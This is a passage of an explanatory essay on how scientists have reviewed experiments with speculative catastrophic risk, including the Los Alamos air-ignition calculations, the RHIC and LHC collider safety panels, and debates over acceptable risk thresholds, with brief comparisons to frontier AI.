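# Independent Scientific Review of Experiments with Speculative Catastrophic Risk

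## Why do these experiments need a special kind of review?

Some scientific experiments carry a small or unknown chance of doing enormous harm far outside the laboratory, in the extreme case to everyone alive. A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible harm of this size that has never occurred, so researchers have to estimate its probability from theory or indirect evidence. Running the experiment to find out would mean taking the risk before knowing whether it is acceptable. Scientists and governments have therefore used review panels to judge in advance whether an experiment or a release is safe enough to go ahead.

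Such reviews have taken place in four fields. One is particle physics, where the worry is about colliders, machines that smash atomic nuclei together at close to the speed of light. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces one review to 1999 press reports that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might make a black hole and destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate.

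Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but worried colleagues talked him out of it. Gain-of-function research here means experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Its defenders hope to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, but its critics fear that the research itself will cause one.

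Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper air to cool the planet. A small outdoor trial releases far too little material to do that, so the debate is largely about what the trial might lead to. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, raises a similar problem today. Some employees of the companies that build it warn that it could lead to human extinction, and AI Impacts points out that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk.

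### Why the ordinary checks fit badly

Scientists' proposals already go through peer review, but reviewers mostly judge whether the method is sound and the question is worth the money. A proposal can pass both tests without anybody asking what would happen if a background assumption about matter or a virus were wrong.

Safety work in aviation and medicine relies heavily on accident statistics, which do not exist for an accident that has never happened. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) quotes a related point that the psychologist Paul Slovic made about nuclear and chemical technology in 1987. The worst consequences are "rare and often delayed", so people cannot rely on statistics or trial and error to manage them.

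People then fall back on estimates, which can be hard to trust, as an example from Johnson, a law professor, shows. In 1997 NASA launched the Cassini probe to Saturn with 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238, on a route that would bring it back past the Earth at 42,300 miles per hour. NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere on the way past at less than one in a million. As part of that total, it put the chance of a burn-up caused by software errors at 3 in a trillion, and by errors in the navigation design at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini went by safely in August 1999. Weeks later NASA lost a different spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units where the rest used metric ones. We can't work out the right figure for Cassini from one loss on a different mission, but the loss suggests that NASA had no good basis for a figure as low as 3 in a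 trillion.

The scientists, their laboratory and perhaps their country gain from the experiment, while a mistake could harm people who never heard of it. The law usually handles this by making whoever causes an injury pay for it. Johnson objects that no defendant can compensate for millions of deaths, so the prospect of a lawsuit does little to change anyone's behaviour beforehand. This problem is worse in the United States, because federal agencies largely judge the risk of their own experiments and sovereign immunity blocks most suits against them. The main statute that lifts this immunity allows only monetary compensation after the damage is done, and it exempts decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion.

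A low probability of catastrophe does not by itself make the risk negligible. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths is equivalent to 100 certain deaths, and that the same chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000. He wants courts to examine such decisions without deferring to the agency. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the precautionary principle (act against a plausible threat before there is proof) incoherent as a general rule, but even he finds it sensible where the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

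### The first case: could a bomb ignite the air?

The earliest known review of this kind took place inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss a bomb that would use fusion, the joining of light nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If each reaction heated its surroundings enough to cause more, fusion would spread around the planet.

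Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question seriously enough to travel halfway across the country by train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that they met at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan and decided that they needed more evidence. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, soon to head the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, did the calculation. He found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Teller later asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem more thoroughly. The fullest surviving account is a classified report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

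Their argument compares the energy that fusion releases with the energy that escapes. Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other and fuse only in a violent collision. The outcome most favourable to ignition is a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, which carries up to 17.7 million electronvolts (the electronvolt is the usual unit of energy for single particles). That energy heats the nuclei nearby, and some of it passes to the electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. So the reaction can spread only if fusion produces heat faster than radiation removes it. The three physicists defined the safety factor as *L*/*P*, where *L* is the rate of energy loss and *P* the rate of production at a given temperature. As long as this ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out. They found that losses always exceeded gains, though the margin narrowed as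 the temperature rose.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the 1946 calculation was made. The calculation was conservative because it used a high guess based on the size of the nucleus. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure the fusion probability, without telling its experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data. The true probability turned out to be lower than the guess, so the 1946 conclusion was correct by a comfortable margin.

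Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the report a fairly definitive refutation, but notes that Konopinski and his co-authors left open a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning and called further work highly desirable. They gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and nothing from which a reader could derive one.

### Compton's three in a million

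In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in the magazine *American Weekly*. By her account, he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would vaporise the Earth, and the calculated figure was "slightly less". AI Impacts calculates that, with 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, this limit equates to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

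Bethe rejected the number twice, for reasons that do not quite match. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, so probabilities were irrelevant. In 2000 Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked him about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected a story that had him gambling with the human race. Kent is inferring this from silence, and Compton died three years after the article appeared. No known calculation supports the number, whoever came up with it. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's better ones. If so, the only person on record as setting a limit had not read the analysis he was comparing with it.

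The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark wants AI companies to repeat Compton's kind of calculation before they release all-powerful systems. Tegmark and three students named the resulting probability the "Compton constant". dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported the same proposal but gave the 1945 odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller than the figure Buck wrote. Horgan's article contains the same error. Asking developers for an explicit estimate is reasonable, but the precedent is weaker than the name "Compton constant" suggests, and the estimated risk from AI is much larger. The median AI researcher in a survey that AI Impacts cites put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 percent, more than ten thousand times Compton's supposed limit.

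### What the Los Alamos review lacked

The physicists who checked the ignition problem were among the best alive, and they got it right. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them for taking it seriously at all but criticizes the conditions they worked under. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so a question about the survival of humanity got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary journal article. The reviewers also badly wanted the bomb to work.

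The review lacked independence, which means that reviewers do not depend on the party under review for money, career, appointment or access to information. Everyone who did the calculations belonged to the project. Nobody was formally assigned to adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to show that the safety argument fails. Teller came closest to this role, since he raised the alarm, but he soon changed his mind and co-authored the report that dismissed it. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists to work the problem from scratch. The project could have done both without breaking secrecy.

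Public reasoning means publishing the argument and evidence behind a verdict so that outsiders can check them. In 1945 that would have meant telling the enemy about the atomic bomb. The later panels were more open. The collider physicists published their reports, and the biologists who met in 1975 to decide the future of recombinant DNA work invited twelve journalists.

Although the ignition study's answer was correct, Ord thinks more review mattered, and he cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the form they were counting on. They expected 5 megatons according to Ord, or 6 according to Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*, and got 15, along with fallout that seriously exposed more than a thousand people. The comparison with the ignition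 study is imperfect, because Bravo's designers needed an accurate number, whereas Konopinski's team had only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and could exaggerate the gains to be safe. But Bravo's designers left a reaction out of their calculation, which a second team might have caught. Caution about the reactions that are included doesn't protect against such an omission.

In form, the 1946 report resembles what engineers now call a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Such an argument covers only that use and setting. The three physicists cleared the bombs "now under consideration" and warned that much larger ones might reach dangerous temperatures. Weapons then grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to tens of megatons, and Wiescher and Langanke describe how the estimated margin shrank and the worry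 persisted through the test programme. AI developers have begun to write safety arguments about their own models, and they face the same difficulty whenever a new model is more capable than the one they assessed.

### Six points of comparison

Reviews in such different fields are hard to compare by their conclusions, so it helps to answer the same six questions about each one, beginning with the Los Alamos study.

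| Point | Question | Los Alamos, 1942–1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Who called for the review, and did they want the experiment to go ahead? | The bomb project's own leaders |
| Members | Who did the reviewing, and what stake did they have? | Project physicists, including the man who raised the alarm |
| Argument examined | What was supposed to show that the experiment was safe? | An energy balance for heated air, with no measured fusion rates |
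| Threshold of acceptable risk | How high a probability would have been too high, and who decided? | No known written limit; Compton's figure surfaced in 1959 |
| Publication | What could outsiders read, and when? | Nothing at the time; the 1946 report stayed classified until 1979 |
| Force of the verdict | Could the review stop the experiment? | Only by persuading the project's leaders |

The threshold needs its own row because physicists and biologists can at best estimate how likely a disaster is. Their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kent complained that this was repeatedly decided case by case, using the personal standards of whichever scientists the people in charge of a facility chose to consult. He wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted the debate to include experts with no stake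 in the result.

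## How were particle colliders judged safe?

Physicists publicly reviewed the dangers of two colliders before they started. Brookhaven built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which mostly collides protons and reaches much higher energies. Each laboratory asked for a review of its own machine, and every review found the machine safe.

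The reviewers' main argument was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Moon and the stars with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could destroy a planet, astronomers ought to see the damage. Physicists spent nine years fixing problems in this argument, mainly because the particles produced in a collider can move much more slowly than those produced by cosmic rays.

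### The 1999 panel at Brookhaven

The alarm began when Walter Wagner, who later went to court over the LHC, wrote a letter to *Scientific American* about black holes at Brookhaven. In the July 1999 issue, the theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make a black hole. But he also raised the possibility of a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that he compared to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but Johnson recounts that the remark set off a surge of questions from the press.

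That same month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, convened a panel of four physicists: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) calls Wilczek the "inadvertent rabble-rouser" of the affair. Jaffe chaired the panel, according to *Take Five for Safety*, a set of Brookhaven safety slides (Craner 2026). None of the four listed Brookhaven as his employer, but the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, was helping to fund all four physicists' research.

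Marburger asked the panel for "a single comprehensive report" on the arguments about each disaster scenario. The panel was to collect and check arguments, and nobody was assigned to build the case against the machine. The panel finished by the end of September. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that evidence, theory or both firmly excluded every scenario, and they saw no reason to delay the start. Brookhaven put the report on its website, and *Reviews of Modern Physics* published a revised version in 2000. Johnson points out that a delay could have benefited CERN, Brookhaven's competitor.

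### The three scenarios

The panel assessed the risk of black holes with a short calculation. A mass *M* squeezed into a radius *R* becomes a black hole when the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*² reaches 1, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* the speed of light. Busza and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a RHIC collision was packed into the smallest space the collision could define, and got a ratio of 10⁻²². The calculation also assumes that gravity follows its familiar laws even at tiny distances, which later became a problem in judging the LHC's safety.

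The second scenario was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a small bubble of it into a lower one. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had studied this in 1983 by counting the cosmic-ray collisions whose effects could have reached us by now. The panel updated their count and found about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions that RHIC would produce in ten years. Even after allowing for the rarity of gold among cosmic rays, the revised report puts the risk at no more than 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The speed of the collision products makes no difference here, because the bubble would expand at the speed of light regardless.

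Most of the report was about strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Some theorists suspected that a strangelet, a lump with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks, might be more stable than a nucleus. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb part of it, becoming larger and briefly positive. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again and attract another nucleus. The panel knew of nothing that would stop this growth once it began. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the Earth could end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

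For this to happen, four things would have to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, even very small lumps last long enough to do harm, RHIC can make such a lump, and the stable form carries a negative charge. The panel gave theoretical reasons to doubt each condition. For example, surface effects should make small lumps fall apart, and the heat of a collision should prevent them from forming. But nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. Busza and colleagues trusted the theory where it indicated a margin of many orders of magnitude, and they also looked for evidence that did not depend on it.

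### What the Moon's survival proves

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly. Both the rays and the lunar soil contain iron, which has a fairly heavy nucleus. The panel estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there over five billion years. A single dangerous strangelet should have converted the Moon into strange matter, and that has not happened.

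Suppose that every collision has the same small probability *p* of making a dangerous strangelet. If there have been *N*(Moon) collisions on the Moon, its survival makes it unlikely that *p* is much larger than 1/*N*(Moon). The expected number of strangelets at RHIC is *p* times the number of collisions there, so:

risk at RHIC < *N*(RHIC) / *N*(Moon)

With 2 × 10¹¹ collisions at RHIC and 10²⁸ on the Moon, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

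Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon differ from those at RHIC in how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever comes out keeps most of the ray's forward motion. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up against other nuclei in the lunar soil before it could stop. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on and their momenta cancel, so a strangelet could come out slowly, survive, and settle in the surrounding matter.

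The collisions on the Moon therefore count only to the extent that their strangelets would also survive. This depends on how fast strangelets emerge, which nobody knew. Busza and colleagues used a model they considered realistic and found that a strangelet's chance of surviving on the Moon could be anything from slightly higher than at RHIC to about 300,000 times lower. They assumed it was a million times lower, which reduces the useful number of lunar collisions from 10²⁸ to 10²², and the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

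Such a figure is a risk bound, an upper limit on a probability. It does not show how far below the limit the true value lies. The panel calculated four bounds, using different assumptions about which natural collisions are a fair comparison. "Lower energy" in the table means the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

| Collisions on the Moon used for comparison | Bound for ten years of RHIC, 1999 version | Revised version, 2000 |
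|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | 1 (no limit) |

The 1999 version gave numbers of strangelets on the Moon. Kent converted the first three cases into the probabilities shown here, and his criticism of how the panel had described them led to the revision.

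The bounds weaken as the natural collisions become more like RHIC's, until in the last row the Moon's survival gives no assurance of safety. Busza and colleagues relied on the first row, arguing that lower-energy collisions are more likely to produce strangelets and that iron would be nearly as good as gold for making them. Both points are reasonable, but they come from theory, so the strongest bound depends partly on the theory it was meant to support.

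In a worse case, strangelets would form only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Those made at RHIC would then be slow while those made on the Moon would be fast, so the Moon's survival would not be useful evidence about RHIC's safety.

### A second argument from exploding stars

Arnon Dar and two colleagues addressed this worst case in a *Physics Letters B* paper, which they finished in the same month as the panel. All three worked in CERN's theory division, and Dar was also at the Technion in Haifa. They did not name anyone who commissioned the work.

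Physicists looked for natural collisions that resemble those in a collider and found them in open space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet almost head-on. A strangelet made there could be slow enough to survive. It would drift in interstellar gas until some of the gas collapsed into a new star, taking the strangelet with it. The strangelet would then consume the star, releasing energy that would look like a supernova.

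Dar and colleagues deliberately made the test hard to pass by assuming that only very heavy nuclei such as gold and lead could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy or above. Under these assumptions, a star like the Sun would contain on average 10¹⁶*p* strangelets, where *p* is again the probability per collision. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. If strangelets cause fewer than half of those supernovae, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹. For RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the total probability must then be below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consume stars very slowly, this bound is about a hundred times weaker.

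The panel considered these assumptions too pessimistic, but its revised paper also described a case the argument doesn't cover. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second and still decay long before a star could form around it. At RHIC, it would have time to stop in matter and start growing, while one made in space would decay harmlessly. The lunar argument doesn't have this weakness, since a strangelet on the Moon has matter all around it. But if strangelets were both short-lived and always slow, neither argument would rule them out.

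Busza and colleagues called this combination highly contrived, but conceded that a worst-case analysis left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) found further scenarios that the bounds did not rule out, though none affected the theoretical case for safety. The safety judgment relied more on that theoretical case than talk of the Moon's survival suggested.

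The two teams were not fully independent. Dar and colleagues thanked Jaffe for discussions, and the panel thanked them for their paper and for later conversations. The LHC, at Dar and colleagues' own laboratory, would spend part of its time colliding lead nuclei, with about 30 times RHIC's energy per beam. Cosmic rays become much rarer as energy rises, so the calculated safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller for these collisions than for RHIC's. Dar and colleagues recommended more work on the LHC case.

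### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN's management asked the LHC Safety Study Group, a group of physicists, for a report, which CERN published in 2003. Most of the group's members worked outside CERN, and the laboratory described them as independent. They found no basis for any conceivable threat.

The 1999 panel had considered it a "pipe dream" that gravity could become strong in any collider of the foreseeable future. But some physicists were proposing that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity is much stronger at very short distances. In some of these theories the LHC could make microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the 2003 group switched to arguing that any such black hole would rapidly evaporate. Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and lose mass,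 and a microscopic one should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

The same article criticizes physicists for abandoning one safety argument after another as theory changed. This is true of the black hole arguments, and it shows that the reviewers were too confident in 1999, but not that their verdict was wrong. However, CERN was relying on Hawking radiation, an effect that was well supported in theory but had never been observed.

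Before the LHC started, CERN's management commissioned an update of the 2003 review from the five-member LHC Safety Assessment Group. John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann worked in CERN's own theory division, and Igor Tkachev was at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) appeared in *Journal of Physics G*. CERN's public web page *Safety of the LHC* describes the 2003 group as independent but does not use the word for this one.

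CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a group of external scientists who advise CERN's governing Council, then reviewed the report and endorsed it. The reviewers of this in-house assessment therefore came from outside the laboratory, but they already advised CERN. Physicists' associations in the United States and Germany also endorsed the conclusions.

Ellis and colleagues estimated that the LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors, and that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes (CERN's web page gives a figure of about a million). The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. These counts would be lower if the cosmic rays were heavy nuclei instead of protons,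 because the energy would be shared among more particles.

For strangelets, the group could draw on years of data from RHIC. Collisions there produced particles in the proportions expected at 1.6 trillion degrees, and strangelets are fragile enough that they are unlikely to form in such heat. Ellis and colleagues compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. At that temperature, each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus almost 300 times rarer. The estimated chance that the LHC's whole programme would make even one ordinary nucleus of ten particles in this way was about 10⁻¹³, and a strangelet of that size should be rarer still. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported the earlier panel's use of iron as a substitute for gold. This evidence was much better than what the 1999 panel had, but physicists could get it only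 by running RHIC, the machine whose safety that panel had been asked to assess.

### Black holes that do not evaporate

The 2008 report took its detailed argument about stable black holes from *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). The assessment group was therefore relying on work by one of its own members, Mangano. Steven Giddings was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and also listed a CERN address. Anonymous referees checked the paper for the journal *Physical Review D*.

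Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate as predicted. They faced the same speed problem as the RHIC panel. A heavy black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly off at nearly the speed of light, but one made at the LHC might move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second and stay here. They expected most black holes made at the LHC to escape but assumed that some would not.

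Electrically charged black holes were easy to assess because they would lose energy in matter as other charged particles do. The Earth could stop those with masses up to about 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and the Sun could stop ones much heavier than any the LHC could make. Both would have collected many of them over billions of years, with no visible effect.

A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It would have about one significant encounter with a particle as it passed through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence about neutral black holes made at the LHC.

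So Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are the remains of dead stars and are far denser than the Sun. If cosmic rays hitting these stars can make neutral, stable black holes, the dense matter should stop some of them. Those black holes would then absorb the matter around them until they had consumed the star. But astronomers observe white dwarfs and neutron stars that are at least a billion years old, so black holes that would have destroyed them sooner than that cannot exist.

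A black hole's growth rate depends on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime. If it is greater, the black hole could destroy the Earth sooner, but similar black holes would already have destroyed the dense stars. The survival of these stars rules out every distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap and leave no gap. To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star. They also allowed for the stars' magnetic fields, which can reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays.

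The black holes in this scenario would form from charged quarks, so most would start out charged. They could lose that charge through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation. For a black hole to be both neutral and stable, that process would have to occur while Hawking radiation did not. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they analysed the case anyway, which gave CERN a second safety argument in case the theory of evaporation was wrong.

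### Rainer Plaga's objections

In August 2008, shortly before the LHC was due to start, Rainer Plaga argued in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008) that Giddings and Mangano had considered too few possibilities, though he accepted their calculations. He listed no institution on the paper.

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga proposed an intermediate case, using a model by the physicists Casadio and Harms in which a small black hole gives off very little radiation at first and more as it grows. In his example, the black hole reaches a mass of about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. Its radiation then pushes matter away strongly enough to stop its growth, but the black hole continues to radiate 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is about a third of the power that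 the Earth receives from the Sun, or 12 megatons of TNT every second.

Such a black hole inside a white dwarf would be too faint to notice and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star, so the existence of old white dwarfs would not rule out such black holes. Plaga also objected that Giddings and Mangano had left out the lightest black holes because physicists have no reliable theory for them. These might pass straight through a white dwarf.

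Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They calculated that a black hole of the size Plaga described would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than he claimed. They said he had applied a relation between mass and radius where it does not hold. His scenario assumed radiation weaker than Hawking's prediction, but his numbers made it far stronger.

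Plaga replied in a revised 2009 paper that he had used the Casadio–Harms formula and that his critics had assumed the standard one. His reply doesn't explain why a black hole with suppressed radiation should be so much brighter than a normal one of the same size, and on this point Giddings and Mangano have the better argument. But they did not respond to his objection about the lightest black holes.

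Casadio and two colleagues then used the same model to argue against catastrophic growth. Plaga objected that their result depended on the assumed scale of the extra dimension. They had used one micrometre, while experiments still allowed up to 44 micrometres. He calculated that growth could become catastrophic above about 15 micrometres.

CERN tells the public that Plaga's conclusions are inconsistent, but its source for this is a reply by Giddings and Mangano, the people he had criticized. CERN does not discuss his answer to that reply.

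Plaga also suggested three precautions that made sense whether or not he was right about the physics. CERN planned to start at more than five times the energy of any earlier collider, and he wanted it to raise the energy in steps of about a factor of two instead. He wanted CERN to analyse a larger share of the collisions than the roughly one in ten million it planned to. He also wanted the detectors to recognize a possible black hole immediately, so that operators could stop the machine and study the event. CERN later reduced the starting energy, but it did so because of technical problems.

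### The lawsuits and later checks

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the LHC until more safety work had been done. The court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, because the American share of the project was too small to count as a major federal action under environmental law. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue.

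European courts also refused to intervene. In August 2008, the European Court of Human Rights rejected an emergency request to stop the start-up, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court turned down a complaint in 2010. None of these courts held a trial in which experts from both sides could test the safety argument.

CERN followed up on one part of its assessment. Ellis and colleagues had pointed out that the first thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough to begin testing the furnace model behind their strangelet argument. In 2011 CERN published an addendum that used the first LHC data from such collisions to confirm the key assumptions.

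The addendum is the only later reassessment on CERN's safety page. The laboratory has since raised the energy to 6.8 TeV per beam, but the 2008 report had already covered 7 TeV. A current upgrade is meant to increase the total number of collisions about tenfold. This makes little difference to the comparison with cosmic rays, which have produced about 100,000 times as many comparable collisions on the Earth alone. A collider with a much higher energy would need a new calculation, because cosmic rays energetic enough to match it would be rarer.

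## How small must the risk be, and can the argument be trusted?

The physicists who reviewed the colliders calculated upper limits on the risk, but nobody had told them how low a limit would be low enough. Kent wrote that this question seemed "never to have been seriously examined". He started from a standard measure in risk analysis, the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × number of people it would kill

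A strangelet disaster in 2000 would have killed everyone, about six billion people. The table applies this figure to the limits published by the two teams of physicists.

| Limit on the risk over ten years of RHIC | Evidence behind it | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | The Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy (1999 version) | 600,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | The same, as revised in 2000 | 60,000 |
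| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Stars, if strangelets consume them very slowly | 12,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Stars, main result | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | The Moon, iron collisions at lower energy (2000) | 0.12 |

Dar and colleagues had called their main result, 2 × 10⁻⁸, "safe and stringent". Kent asked readers to imagine that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He was sure that no government would have approved it, and guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below ten.

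A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, which makes it sound harmless. Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply it by the world's population. Kent justified the multiplication with two common principles of risk policy. The first is that a gamble is at least as bad as its average loss. People usually treat gambles this way, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The second is that a disaster that kills a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as one that kills one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. De Rújula's remark, as Kent quotes it, gives no reason to reject either principle.

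### How the RHIC panel changed its wording

In their 1999 report, Busza and colleagues wrote that two of their weaker limits, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, still left "a comfortable margin of error". They also described Dar's result as a hundred million times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". That value was the chance per collision at which RHIC could expect to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years. One would be enough to destroy the Earth, so at their threshold for safety, catastrophe was more likely than not.

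Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit works out to 2 × 10⁻⁹ strangelets per year, which adds up to one expected strangelet over that period.

In a note added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed that the panel had mistaken strong evidence against a near-certain disaster for strong evidence against a much smaller risk. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the risk at RHIC is only one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one, and the Moon has a 37 percent chance (*e*⁻¹) of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk that small. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the limits would be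 about three times weaker than those in the table.

After Kent's criticism, the panel removed the reassuring phrases. In the revised paper, it wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". It also admitted that the limits would fail under some pessimistic assumptions, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead.

Kent thought this was an adequate scientific correction, but he was troubled that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had neither sought a new authorization nor told the press about the revised case. He thought it should have done both. He understood that the US government had authorized RHIC partly on the basis of the original report. *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) had quoted the panel's chair as finding "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. In April 2003 the laboratory's website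 still directed readers to the unrevised report. Johnson adds that by 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without any new safety assessment.

The grounds for the verdict had changed. The public had heard that the Moon's survival was reassurance enough, and the panel no longer claimed this. Anyone who had approved the experiment for that reason should have had a chance to reconsider, even though Brookhaven could have answered that the verdict was the same and the revised limits were ten times stronger.

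### Borrowing a limit from nuclear waste

Kent also compared the RHIC limits with the rules for other hazards. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below 10⁻⁵, and to go on reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. An accident of the kind the board had in mind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five as a representative number and scaled the limit to a disaster that kills everyone:

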